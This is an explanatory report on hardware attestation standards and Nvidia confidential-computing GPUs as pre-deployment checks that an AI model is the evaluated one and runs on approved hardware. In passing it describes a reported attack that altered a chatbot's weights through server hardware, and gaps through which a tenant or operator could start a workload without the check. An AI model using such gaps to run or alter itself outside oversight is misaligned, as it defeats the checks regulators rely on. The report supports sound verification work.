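# Standards for verifying AI workloads before deployment with hardware security features

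## What a check before deployment has to establish

In remote attestation, a computer sends another party a signed statement about its hardware and software, which that party uses to decide how far to trust the machine. Many servers and a growing number of AI accelerators, the specialised processors that run AI models, can produce such statements. The statements could also help determine whether an AI workload is allowed to run. A workload is a program, together with its model, data and settings, that runs as one job on one or more processors. A pre-deployment check is an automated test that the workload and its hardware must pass before the workload starts, or before it receives the keys it needs.

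Take a hypothetical case. A developer has a language model that passed a safety evaluation, and wants to serve it from 1,024 accelerators that belong to a cloud operator in another country. A third party, perhaps a government agency, wants assurance before the model answers its first request. Its inspectors cannot easily visit the data centre, and a visit would not tell them what software the chips are running. They need answers to five questions:

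1. Are the chips genuine?
2. Is their firmware, the low-level software that controls a device's hardware, an approved and current version?
3. Are the program and the model the ones that the evaluators tested?
4. Do the answers cover every device in the job?
5. Who decides whether the workload may start, and what happens if a device fails?

A good answer to one of these questions does not make up for a bad answer to another. Researchers at the security firm Eclypsium changed a chatbot's answers by tampering with the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) through the server hardware, according to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. Checking only the stored model file would probably miss such an attack. Nvidia, whose platform the researchers used, replied that strong memory protections can block it, so a check would also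 have to confirm that the operator has switched those protections on.

### Two meanings of "pre-deployment"

In AI policy, "pre-deployment" usually refers to tests of a model's behaviour before its release. OpenAI's agreements with four outside evaluators cover tests of this kind. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators receive access to internal material such as checkpoints, the saved intermediate versions of a model, and that one of them will study some unreleased models. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes guidance in which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency uses the word in the same sense for AI agents with reduced safeguards that developers are still training and evaluating.

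Cloud engineers deal with a different event, the moment when software assigns a job to a machine. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how an attestation service can examine each server and publish the result as a label. The orchestrator, the program that distributes jobs across a data centre, then launches sensitive workloads only on servers with the right label. Attestation standards address this kind of pre-deployment check, which determines which servers a workload may run on. It does not test how the model would reply to a dangerous request.

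An evaluator can publish a fingerprint of the exact model it tested, and an attestation can then show that the machines loaded a model with that fingerprint. The attestation cannot show that the test was good or that the model is safe.

The tests themselves are open to doubt. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds evaluations, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so a pass may reflect familiarity with the questions. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) finds that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's testing systems. Outsiders also may not know what a pass required. The US government finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework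 for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs purely on institutional faith. Attestation can replace some of that faith with evidence of which model ran, but judging the quality of the evaluation requires other evidence.

### The technical parts

A **hash** is a short fingerprint of a file. A hash function turns an input of any size into an output of fixed length, often 256 bits. Changing a single weight in a model of several hundred gigabytes changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. When a device hashes its firmware, settings or a model file, engineers call the result a **measurement**. The expected measurement is the **reference value**, which the component's maker normally publishes.

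Hashes show only whether two files are identical. If the cloud operator in the example converts the model to a lower numerical precision to make it run faster, the hash will change as completely as if the operator had substituted an unrelated model. Either the evaluators have to test and hash the converted version, or someone has to vouch for the conversion.

A **digital signature** shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since. The signer holds a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. In the scheme that the Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) sets out for lay readers, each device contains its own key pair and uses it to sign claims, meaning single items of information about its identity or state. (The group is an industry body that writes specifications for security hardware.)

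A certificate is a signed statement that links a public key to a named holder, which the key alone does not identify. A **certificate chain** is a series of certificates. The manufacturer might use its main key to sign a certificate for a product line, and the product line's key to sign one for each chip. Whoever checks a chip follows the signatures up to a key they already hold and trust. If one manufacturer made all 1,024 accelerators, its main public key is enough to check them all.

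The chain establishes who made a chip, but the third party needs to know more, because a genuine accelerator may be in the wrong building or belong to somebody else. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. It needs a list of those laptops as well as the manufacturer's certificate. The chain also depends on the factory's security, because an attacker who obtains the device keys there can forge evidence that passes every later check.

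A **root of trust** is the small part of a device that people have to trust because nothing beneath it can check it. When a server starts, each piece of firmware measures the next before handing over control, so a change anywhere in the sequence shows up in the measurements. Nothing measures the first piece. Designers often put it in read-only memory, which makes it hard to tamper with. Bartock and colleagues warn in the 2022 report that this also makes it impossible to patch, and they advise keeping it as small as possible.

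The last part is the **trusted execution environment**, an isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter by ordinary means. On a normal server, the operator controls the operating system and can inspect anything in memory. In a trusted execution environment, the hardware blocks the operating system's access, and many designs also encrypt the memory. The Trusted Computing Group notes that a malicious host can still infer or influence what happens inside through side channels, which are indirect traces such as timing. The protection also has to cover the accelerators, since AI workloads spend much of their time there. Google's TPU 8tx system is meant to do this. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that AMD, which supplies the host processors, says the system checks each accelerator's identity and security configuration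 before giving it direct access to protected memory.

### One attestation from start to finish

The usual vocabulary for attestation comes from RFC 9334, the architecture by Birkholz and colleagues. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published it in January 2023, according to the IETF's *RFC 9334 on Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (2023). It is an informational document, outside the IETF's standards track, and it leaves message formats to other specifications. Its main contribution is a set of roles:

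- The **attester** is the device that produces evidence, a set of claims about itself.
- The **verifier** checks the evidence and issues an attestation result.
- The **relying party** acts on the result, for instance by releasing a key.
- The **endorser**, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the attester's keys and capabilities.
- The **reference value provider**, often the manufacturer again, supplies the values to compare with the evidence.

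Two other roles set policy. The verifier owner sets the rules for judging evidence, and the relying party owner sets the rules for acting on the results.

A NIST draft, Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, follows one attestation for an encrypted AI model. The attester is a workload inside a virtual machine, a software-defined computer, which an Intel processor isolates on Microsoft's cloud. The exchange runs as follows:

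1. The workload creates a fresh key pair and keeps the private key. It obtains signed evidence about the virtual machine, with the new public key attached, and sends this to the verifier, a service that Intel runs.
2. The verifier evaluates the evidence and returns a signed token, which is the attestation result.
3. The workload forwards the token to a key broker, which is the relying party, and asks for the key to the model.
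4. The broker compares the values in the token with the reference values in its release policy. If they all match, it asks a key management system for the model key, and that system applies a separate policy of its own.
5. The broker encrypts the model key so that only this workload can open it. The workload then decrypts the model and can begin to answer requests.

The policy can require an approved version of the model, up-to-date firmware and verified hardware. If the comparison fails, the model stays encrypted. A failed check must have a consequence like this. According to the Trusted Computing Group, a verifier that only writes attestations to a log nobody reads does nothing for security.

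RFC 9334 calls this arrangement the passport model, because the attester carries its result to the relying party much as a traveller carries a passport. In the background-check model, the relying party instead receives the raw evidence and forwards it to a verifier. In both models, the third party in the example can work with results in one common form and does not have to understand each vendor's evidence.

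Results also go out of date. To rule out a replay of an old attestation, a verifier can send the attester a nonce, a random number that the attester must include in what it signs. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the nonce proves only that the attester signed after receiving it. The attester may have collected the claims much earlier, and its state can change just after it signs.

NIST's worked example involves one virtual machine and no accelerators. For larger systems, RFC 9334 describes a composite device, such as a router with several slots, in which each slot produces its own evidence. A lead attester collects this evidence, adds evidence about the device's layout and sends everything to the verifier. If a job uses 1,024 accelerators with eight in each server, it has 128 servers and 128 such collections, which someone must combine into one composite attestation. The verifier also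 needs a list of the expected devices, because without it a set of 1,023 valid attestations would look complete. Even 1,024 valid attestations do not show that all the chips are working on the same job.

The check also needs rules for handling failure. In RFC 9334, the relying party treats a device as non-compliant until it receives an authentic result that satisfies its own policy. The passport process can fail because the evidence does not satisfy the verifier's policy, the result does not satisfy the relying party's policy, or the verifier is unreachable. In the last case, a network fault could keep a sound cluster idle.

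False alarms are a bigger problem in larger systems. Suppose each healthy accelerator has a probability *p* of failing its check by mistake, independently of the others. The probability that all 1,024 pass is (1 − *p*)^1024. If *p* is one in a thousand, this is about 36 per cent, so nearly two in three starts would stall even though all the accelerators were healthy. Raising it to 99 per cent requires a *p* of about one in 100,000. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one bad attestation signal can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly rejected, and that large AI machines can tolerate almost no missing parts. An operator will therefore want permission to retry, swap in a spare or override the result, and whoever grants that permission will have much of the control over the check.

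### Who asks for the check, and whom they distrust

Four kinds of user might want such a check, and each of them distrusts someone different.

The customer, a developer renting accelerators, mainly distrusts the cloud operator and the other tenants on the operator's machines. The customer can rely on the chip manufacturer as an outside witness, at least while the manufacturer and the operator are separate companies. The Trusted Computing Group observes that this separation makes collusion less likely but is weakening as cloud companies build more of their own chips.

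The cloud operator distrusts its supply chain and, in a sense, its own fleet, so it has to find counterfeit parts, outdated firmware and machines in the wrong data centre. It is best placed to do so because it chooses the vendors and controls which software goes on which machines. Customers see little of this and depend on the few signals the operator exposes.

A regulator has reason to distrust both the developer and the operator, because both gain when the workload starts. The closest use that Bartock and colleagues (2022) describe is the compliance audit, in which attestation reports and key-release records show afterwards that data and workloads ran only on compliant machines. To prevent a workload from starting, a regulator needs a say in the key-release policy beforehand and should get the model's hash from the evaluator, not the developer.

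A treaty partner, meaning a state that has agreed limits on AI with another state, is in the hardest position. It distrusts the other state's government, which may be able to give orders to the developer, the operator and perhaps the chip manufacturer at once. The Trusted Computing Group considers a government that compels a cloud provider to install compromised software, and concludes that an opaque hash gives no meaningful assurance in that case. The certificate chain is also in doubt if the same government can access the keys at the top of it. Birkholz and colleagues note that someone who physically holds a device can attack it in ways that others cannot, so a verifier may reasonably trust a machine on its own premises but not an identical one on somebody else's. All 1,024 accelerators in the example are on somebody else's premises, and proposals for treaty verification have to assume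 that the operator may be hostile.

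## Standards for proving a computer's state, up to 2023

Engineers first built attestation for office computers and cloud servers, beginning with a chip that records which software a computer has loaded. Later specifications gave smaller components their own identities, defined the messages for querying them and set common formats for the results. A pre-deployment check on an AI server would use several of these interfaces together.

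### The Trusted Platform Module

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security component that reports on a computer's state and has memory separate from the computer's. It can be a chip on the motherboard or a program that runs in a protected mode of the main processor. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) lets the computer interact with the TPM only through a defined set of commands, so software on the computer cannot directly overwrite the TPM's data.

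Measurements go into the TPM's platform configuration registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the registers that record the start-up process. It can only extend them. As Osborn and Challener (2013) explain, the TPM joins the register's old value to the new measurement, hashes the two together and stores the result:

new = H(old || measurement)

H is the hash function, and the two bars mean that one value follows directly after the other.

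Suppose a server starts in two steps, and its register begins at zero:

1. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, and sends the measurement *b* to the TPM. The register becomes R1 = H(0 || *b*). Only then does the bootloader start.
2. The bootloader hashes the kernel, the core of the operating system, and sends the measurement *k*. The register becomes R2 = H(R1 || *k*), and the kernel starts.

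For example, a toy rule could multiply the register's old value by 7, add the new measurement, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. If the bootloader's measurement *b* is 12 and the kernel's measurement *k* is 30, the register goes from 0 to 12 and then to 17. If the same measurements arrive in the opposite order, it goes from 0 to 30 and then to 28. If altering the bootloader changes its measurement to 13, the register ends at 24 in the original order, even though the kernel is unchanged.

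The order matters because each program controls the machine until it starts the next one. A security monitor that starts before an untrusted driver can inspect the driver. If it starts afterwards, the driver may already have disabled it.

An altered bootloader could send the TPM a false measurement of the kernel, but the register already contains the bootloader's own measurement. To hide the change, the attacker would need a false measurement that brings the register back to the expected value. This is easy with the toy rule, where a measurement of 23 takes the register from 13 to 17. With a real hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find such a measurement.

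Birkholz and colleagues point out that the TPM depends on another component to supply its measurements. A genuine TPM would therefore record good measurements even if the machine had falsified them. The Trusted Computing Group addresses this with two certificates. One certifies that the TPM is genuine. The other, from the computer's manufacturer, certifies that this TPM is in this computer and has a trusted path from the code that takes the first measurement.

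The TPM reports its registers to a verifier in a **quote**. The verifier sends a nonce, and the TPM signs it together with a digest of the chosen registers, using an attestation key. Malware could try to have the same key sign false register values. To prevent this, the TPM puts a fixed header on every message it generates from its own state, and does not let the attestation key sign outside data that begins with that header.

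A quote can show that a computer's state differs from the expected one, but its single final value does not show what differs. The computer therefore keeps an **event log**, which lists the measurements in order and describes each one. The verifier starts from zero, applies the update rule to each entry and compares the result with the quote. If they match, the log contains the same measurements that the TPM received. The descriptions are less reliable because the register may not protect them, so a verifier that finds "approved bootloader" beside an unfamiliar hash should rely on the hash.

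The verifier still has to know which hashes are acceptable. The Trusted Computing Group describes two methods: the verifier can keep a list of known good and bad hashes, or the computer can record who signed each piece of code and the verifier can trust certain signers. Trusting a signer saves work when software changes often, but reputable signers sometimes publish code with security holes. The group's specification therefore recommends recording both the signer and the hash when particular versions may have to be revoked. For AI models, a rule that trusts the developer's signature would admit every model the developer releases, while a rule based on the hash would admit only the one that the evaluators tested.

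Privacy also shaped the design. Each TPM has a unique key, which observers could use to link a person's activities, so the Trusted Computing Group encourages separate signing keys for separate purposes. An outside authority can certify that a key belongs to a genuine TPM without revealing which one. This protects a laptop's owner, but an inspector counting the machines in a data centre needs to know which TPM each key belongs to, because one machine with several anonymous keys could pass for several machines.

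The earliest version listed on the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page dates from March 2013. Two years later the specification became an international standard, ISO/IEC (2015), which covers only the TPM, with some guidance for the computer around it. The group still revises the specification, and a March 2026 version adds a signature method for attestation keys that should withstand quantum computers, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026).

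### DICE: an identity that depends on the firmware

A server also contains network cards, storage drives and controllers, many of which have no TPM. The Trusted Computing Group designed a simpler scheme for these parts, the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), which needs little more than a secret number and a way to keep it hidden.

Each device holds a secret *s*0 that no other device has. When the device starts, code in read-only memory hashes the first layer of changeable firmware, F1, and combines the hash with the secret. F1 then does the same for the next layer, F2:

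*s*1 = KDF(*s*0, H(F1))

*s*2 = KDF(*s*1, H(F2))

A key derivation function (KDF) turns one secret into another in a way that is impractical to reverse. Each layer passes the new secret to the next layer and makes its own secret inaccessible before that layer starts. Each layer can also use its secret to generate a key pair for signing.

If somebody changes F2, *s*1 stays the same but *s*2 changes, along with the keys that depend on it. A change to F1 alters both secrets. Modified firmware on a DICE device therefore leads to a different signing key, and it cannot sign as the old version because it never receives that version's secret. On a computer with a TPM, the signing key stays the same and modified firmware changes the register value it signs.

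The scheme also helps a device recover from an attack. If an attacker exploits a flaw in F1 and steals *s*1, they can impersonate the device until verifiers stop accepting the flawed version. Once the manufacturer patches F1, the device derives a new secret from *s*0, which the attacker never had.

A legitimate update also changes the keys, so the new keys need certificates. In a typical design, a lower layer with a stable key signs a certificate for the layer above it and includes that layer's firmware hash. The verifier follows these certificates down to the manufacturer's key. As with a TPM, the verifier still needs a list of acceptable firmware hashes.

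The proof depends on the secret *s*0, which the device can generate itself or the factory can inject. The Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023) recommends that devices generate their own, because injection exposes the secret to attack. It acknowledges that manufacturers tend to prefer injection, since outside equipment generates keys much faster. Manufacturers have to report which method they used, which should matter to a treaty partner because a factory that injects secrets could keep copies of them.

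### SPDM: how a server queries a component

A component with an identity also needs a way to present it. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) defines the messages for this. Its publisher, DMTF, is an industry body that writes standards for managing computers, and version 1.0 dates from December 2019. One side, the requester, is typically the server's management controller or main processor. The other, the responder, is the component. A typical exchange has six parts:

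1. **Version.** The server asks which versions of SPDM the component supports, and they use one that both understand.
2. **Capabilities.** The component lists its functions, for instance whether it can sign measurements.
3. **Algorithms.** The server offers a set of hash and signature algorithms, and the component selects from them.
4. **Certificates.** The server asks for short digests of the component's certificate chains. If it has not seen a chain before, it requests the whole chain and checks it up to the manufacturer's key.
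5. **Challenge.** The server sends a nonce, and the component signs it with the private key that matches its certificate.
6. **Measurements.** The server requests firmware hashes, version numbers or settings, and can ask the component to sign them along with another nonce.

The challenge is necessary because certificates are public, so a counterfeit card could present a chain copied from a genuine one. A server that had cached the genuine chain would recognise the digest and skip the full check, but the counterfeit would fail the challenge because it does not have the private key. The signature also covers the earlier messages, so an attacker on the connection cannot force the use of a weak algorithm by editing the list of algorithms undetected.

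SPDM defines the same messages for every supplier, but many of its features are optional. Two components can both support the protocol while only one can sign a challenge, so a buyer has to specify which options it needs. Makers of AI accelerators later adopted SPDM for their devices, and their buyers have to do the same.

### What the cloud operators added

The Open Compute Project, which Facebook, Intel and Rackspace founded in 2011, publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware. It released its attestation requirements in November 2020, arguing that cloud companies cannot rely on purchasing contracts alone to make sure the server parts they buy from suppliers around the world are secure. A company might want to know, for example, whether a network adapter still holds the firmware its manufacturer installed.

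The requirements make several optional features mandatory. Every component must have a unique, unchangeable identity key and must sign challenges, which SPDM left optional. Each layer of firmware must record the next one before running it. The measurements must cover everything that affects the component's security but leave out settings that change often and do not affect it, since each change would produce a new hash and perhaps a false alarm.

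Software alone must also not be able to reset a component's measurements while the component keeps running. Otherwise, in the toy example, an attacker could run altered firmware, reset the register to zero, and feed it 12 and 30. The measurements must reflect any debugging functions that could weaken security. If firmware is stored on an external memory chip, the component must check it on every read, because someone could change it between the check and its use. The same risk arises if a server hashes an AI model's file on disk and later reads the file again to load it into an accelerator.

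A server can also use component attestation to control which components join the machine, before an orchestrator assigns any workload. It can hold the main data connection to its components in reset while it queries them over a separate channel, and release the connection only when their responses pass its checks. Components should be able to report their capabilities within 15 seconds of receiving power. If a component fails, the server can admit it anyway, repair it, isolate it or disable it.

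In the Open Compute Project's model, each component attests only to its own state. A storage drive may send its messages through a bridge, but the bridge does not attest to the drive's state. A server with eight accelerators therefore has to query all eight, and the document does not define a combined result for them.

A new version in June 2023 added a profile for SPDM, a document that specifies which of the general standard's options to use. Components that support SPDM must support version 1.2 or higher. They must also take fresh measurements on request, which addresses the problem that a recent signature may cover old claims. The required commands include ones that let an owner get a certificate request from the component and install a new certificate. A cloud operator can use these to mark the devices it owns, and the key in the request must still trace back to the manufacturer.

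Parts of the profile are unclear enough that suppliers could reasonably disagree about what conformance requires. In the table of required capabilities, components "should" support signed measurements, but the document's summary lists signing among the things every component must do. The list of algorithms is headed "recommended", but the text below it describes the same algorithms as required. The profile also allows two formats for the attestation report, so a verifier that accepts any conforming component must be able to read both.

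### From evidence to a result

SPDM delivers evidence to the server that contains the component. An outside party, such as the customer or the government agency in the earlier example, needs a way to receive evidence or results over a network. RFC 9334 describes two routes: the attester sends the outside party a verifier's result in the passport model, or its own raw evidence in the background-check model.

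The choice of route affects which formats have to match. With a passport, the relying party never reads the evidence, so the attester and the verifier can use any format for it, but the result must be in a format the relying party can read. Birkholz and colleagues conclude that for this route a standard for results matters more than a standard for evidence. In a background check, the relying party forwards the evidence without reading it, so it also needs to be able to read only the result.

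A passport is convenient when several parties need the same answer. For example, a job could obtain one result and show it to three key brokers. But the attester can still present a result after its state has changed, so the relying party has to limit how old a result may be. In a background check, the relying party requests the result itself, but the evidence passes through it. That evidence can reveal which firmware a machine runs, and therefore which known weaknesses it has. A cloud operator may be willing to share this with the chip manufacturer but not with a foreign government.

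Freshness is harder to manage in a large system. A verifier that uses nonces has to keep track of one for each request, which means at least 1,024 for the example job. RFC 9334 describes an alternative called epoch identifiers. A central service periodically sends the same identifier to every attester and verifier, and the attesters include the latest one in their evidence. The verifier needs to remember only a few recent identifiers, however many devices there are. The checks take less work but are less exact, since evidence from any moment in the current period looks equally fresh. A trustworthy clock would allow precise timestamps, but many trusted execution environments do not have one.

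The main format for both evidence and results is the **Entity Attestation Token** (EAT). An EAT is a signed set of labelled claims, encoded in a compact binary format or in JSON, a text format common in web services. The claims defined by the standard include the nonce, a unique device identifier, the hardware model, debugging status and software measurements. A token can also contain submodules with the claims of separate parts, so a server's token could hold one submodule for each accelerator.

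Most of these claims are optional. One manufacturer's token might contain a firmware hash and another's only a version number, and both would be valid. A profile has to specify which claims must appear, how to encode them and which algorithms to use. EAT has a field that identifies the profile, but each industry has to write its own profile.

EAT was still a draft when Bartock and colleagues cited it in their 2022 report for NIST, and when the Open Compute Project made it one of the two report formats in its 2023 profile. The IETF published the final version on its standards track as RFC 9711 in April 2025. Components designed before then may follow an older draft, and a verifier may have to allow for the differences.

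The **Concise Reference Integrity Manifest** (CoRIM) is a format for the reference values that a verifier compares with a device's evidence. A manufacturer uses it to publish a signed file of statements such as "on this model of network card, the firmware should have this hash". The file can also include endorsements, such as a claim that a chip resists a certain kind of attack, and the public keys of particular devices. A verifier that reads CoRIM could load manifests from many suppliers without separate software for each.

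CoRIM has progressed more slowly than EAT and was still an Internet-Draft in late 2025, partly because of how the IETF divided the work. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* page lists a separate document that extends RFC 9334 with more detail on reference values and endorsements, because both topics were outside the working group's charter when it developed the architecture. The group had named the role of reference value provider but was not authorized to define what the provider would send.

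### Who wrote the standards, and what they left open

Chip companies had a hand in nearly all of these documents, and companies that run clouds joined several of them.

| Document | Publisher and date | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| TPM 2.0 Library | Trusted Computing Group, from 2013 | About 100 people, from companies including Intel, AMD, Arm, Microsoft, IBM, Infineon and Nvidia, and from US, British, French and German government agencies |
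| DICE | Trusted Computing Group, 2018 | A working group in which Microsoft engineers played a leading part |
| SPDM | DMTF, 2019 | Members of an industry body that includes server and chip manufacturers |
| Attestation of System Components | Open Compute Project, 2020 and 2023 | Engineers from IBM, Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Intel, Broadcom and smaller security and chip firms |
| Hardware-Enabled Security | NIST, 2022 | Bartock and colleagues, from NIST, Intel, AMD, Arm, IBM, Cisco and a consultancy |
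| RFC 9334 | IETF, 2023 | Birkholz and colleagues, from Fraunhofer SIT, Microsoft, Intel, Huawei and a software consultancy |
| EAT | IETF, 2025 | Engineers from Qualcomm and security consultancies |
| CoRIM | IETF, draft | Engineers from Arm, Intel, Huawei, Fraunhofer SIT and Linaro |

Cloud operators had the most direct reason to take part. They buy from many suppliers and constantly replace parts, so a common protocol lets them check a whole fleet with one set of tools. The Open Compute Project's requirements also give a component's owner a key that controls updates to its critical settings, so the operator depends less on the supplier after the sale.

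Chip vendors probably supported the standards for commercial reasons, since a vendor that sells to several cloud companies would rather implement one protocol than a different one for each customer. The standards also place few requirements on the inside of a product. The Open Compute Project treats the detailed contents of a component as out of scope, and the vendors who contributed to the 2022 NIST report each had an appendix to describe their own technology.

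These interests help to explain why the participants agreed on how devices should communicate but left the expected values and the rules for acceptance to each deployment. The strongest evidence for this reading is in the Open Compute Project's requirements. A server must verify a component's certificates and signatures, but comparing the results with a list of expected devices and measurements is optional. The document explicitly leaves each implementation to decide whether to admit components that cannot attest, what to do when a certificate expires while the part is in a warehouse, and whether an error should stop the process or only be logged.

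One acceptance method the document mentions is to trust a component the first time it appears and then check that its measurements stay the same. This detects later changes, but if someone tampered with the component before delivery, the altered firmware becomes the standard for every later check.

Two cloud operators could therefore both follow the requirements and reach opposite decisions about the same accelerator. One might refuse any device with outdated firmware, while the other records a warning and starts the job. A government agency told only that both operators "use standard attestation" would know very little about which machines each admits.

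In the 2022 NIST report by Bartock and colleagues, the cloud operator is responsible for defining the allowlist, the set of firmware versions and measurements that the attestation service accepts. The rules for releasing a key can be any set of conditions. The operator can also attach asset tags to a server, such as its location or the department that uses it, and store a hash of them in the TPM. A later quote can show that a tag has not changed since the operator wrote it, but not that the server is in the place the tag names.

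The documents did set some limits on what counts as acceptable reporting, such as the Open Compute Project's rule that measurements must reveal dangerous debugging functions. The Trusted Computing Group's TPM specification also allows an outside party to issue a signed credential for a software measurement and the state it represents, which is close to a reference value, but it does not require anyone to do so.

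Agreement on communication was incomplete too. The Open Compute Project's document allows message formats from Project Cerberus, another of the organization's security designs, as well as SPDM. Under RFC 9334, a verifier may receive evidence in several encodings and translate it, and Birkholz and colleagues describe evidence as often very specific to the device and vendor. By 2023 a cloud operator could expect a modern component to sign a fresh statement about its firmware in a documented form, though the claims could vary between components.

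Leaving acceptance rules open made sense for the original users. A bank and a games company may run the same server but tolerate different risks, and a fixed international list of approved firmware would be out of date after the next security patch. The Open Compute Project permits several methods for a similar reason, and describes the necessary certainty as a balance of risk tolerance, cost and ease of use. In most of these cases, the party that sets the policy also suffers if it is too lax. That changes when a regulator relies on the operator's policy, because the operator gains from each job it starts.

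Bartock and colleagues describe how software on a server can measure files and directories that the operator selects and extend the results into the TPM. An operator could use this method today to record an AI model's hash, but none of the documents from this period specifies which files make up a model, in what order to hash them or which register should hold the result. Two operators running identical weights could therefore report different values.

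## Accelerators that prove their state, 2022 to 2026

A protected virtual machine hides its memory from the cloud operator, but for years this protection did not extend beyond the main processor. A language model does nearly all its arithmetic on accelerators called GPUs. To use a GPU, a program copies the model's weights and the user's prompt to it from the processor's memory over a connection called PCI Express (PCIe). The operator could read that copy, even without access to the virtual machine's memory. Attestation had the same gap, because the processor's evidence covered the virtual machine but not the GPU.

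*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that processors that support protected virtual machines address this risk by blocking devices from the virtual machines' private memory. This keeps the data safe but also prevents the GPU from processing it. Nvidia announced a solution in 2022 with the H100, the first chip of its Hopper generation. Red Hat (2026) calls the H100 the first GPU to protect the confidentiality and integrity of data and code in use. Nvidia gave customers early access to the feature in July 2023 and made it generally available in February 2024.

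### One GPU starts in confidential mode

The start-up that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe needs a GPU in confidential mode and an Intel or AMD processor that can isolate a virtual machine. It goes roughly as follows:

1. **Mode.** The operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it.
2. **Verified boot.** Circuits in the chip check Nvidia's signature on each piece of firmware and run only firmware that passes. The hardware then prevents any change to it until the next reset.
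3. **Encrypted session.** The operator assigns the whole GPU to one protected virtual machine. Nvidia's driver, running inside that machine, opens an SPDM session with the GPU's firmware, and the two agree on a secret key.
4. **Signed report.** The GPU signs its measurements and a nonce with a private key that Nvidia fused into the chip at the factory.
5. **Comparison.** A verifier follows the GPU's certificates up to Nvidia, asks whether Nvidia has revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values.
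6. **Result token.** If everything matches, the verifier issues a signed token. A key broker can then release the key to the model, and the virtual machine can start work on the GPU.

The second step relies on Nvidia's signature, which may cover an old version with a known flaw. The fifth step shows which version is running, so a customer can refuse a flawed one.

In the third step, the driver and the GPU use a Diffie-Hellman exchange to establish a shared key over a connection that the operator can watch. In a toy version, both sides start with the numbers 5 and 23. The driver picks a secret number, 3, and sends the remainder of 5³ divided by 23, which is 10. The GPU picks its own secret number, 4, and sends the remainder of 5⁴ divided by 23, which is also 4. The driver then raises the 4 it received to the power 3, and the GPU raises 10 to the power 4. Both get 18 after dividing by 23 and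 keeping the remainder. An eavesdropper sees only 10 and 4, and with numbers of realistic size, nobody knows a practical way to recover the secrets from what was sent.

An operator could still sit in the middle and run a separate exchange with each side, so the GPU also has to prove its identity with the key that Nvidia certified.

From then on, data passes through a **bounce buffer**, which is ordinary memory that both the virtual machine and the GPU can access. The driver encrypts the data and writes it to the buffer, then the GPU copies it into its own memory and decrypts it. Nvidia protects commands and GPU programs the same way, because an attacker who could alter them would not need to read the data. Each message carries a tag that depends on the key and the contents, so the receiver can detect any change. Both sides also keep a counter that is used in the encryption. If an attacker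 records a message and sends it again, decryption fails because the receiver's counter has already advanced.

Only the two ends of the session can rely on the tags to authenticate messages. Both ends hold the same key, so either could have made any message, and a recording of the traffic would not be proof to anyone else. A regulator or other outsider has to rely on the signed report.

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that programs may run on the GPU only after attestation succeeds. However, the software that marks the GPU as ready runs inside the tenant's own virtual machine. This protects a tenant who wants the check, but a tenant who wants to avoid it could mark the GPU as ready without attestation. To stop a developer from starting an unapproved job, another party would have to hold something the job needs, such as the model key.

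### What Nvidia has to supply after the sale

The verifier depends on Nvidia for services as well as the chip. Nvidia's *Cloud Services* documentation lists one service that verifies attestations, one that publishes signed files of reference values, and one that reports whether a certificate is still good. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the verification result covers several checks for the certificates behind the firmware's reference values alone: whether they are valid, expired, invalid or revoked, whether the revocation response is properly signed, and whether that response contains the nonce from the request.

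A sound GPU can fail verification because the verifier lacks reference values or certificate status. The forum thread *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?* points to a version of the H200's firmware for which Nvidia's service had no reference file. Even if the chip was genuine and the firmware unaltered, a verifier had nothing to compare the measurements with. Customers can run their own verifier, but it still has to fetch reference values and certificate status over the network, and those requests time out at a site with no outside connection. Military and other closed data centres would need an agreed way to import the files and a rule for how old they may be.

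The attestation report also contains only firmware and driver measurements and confirmation that confidential mode is on, according to a user who asked, in *Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran*, whether it could identify the program or model on the GPU. Two GPUs running different models can therefore send the same measurements. Linking a model's hash to this evidence requires additional software, which several groups have since prototyped.

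Any acceptance policy should address the developer version of confidential mode on Nvidia's chips, which keeps encryption on but leaves the performance counters working. Those counters can leak information about a job, so the full mode disables them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) discusses proposals to adapt the same counters to measure how much computation a job performs. The current full mode could not give a regulator both confidentiality and that kind of metering.

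Outsiders cannot inspect much of Nvidia's confidential computing system. For *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) had to piece the design together from scattered public information and their own experiments. Nvidia's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks. A company renting GPUs from a reputable cloud provider may accept that limit, but a treaty partner probably cannot.

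### How a virtual machine accepts a device

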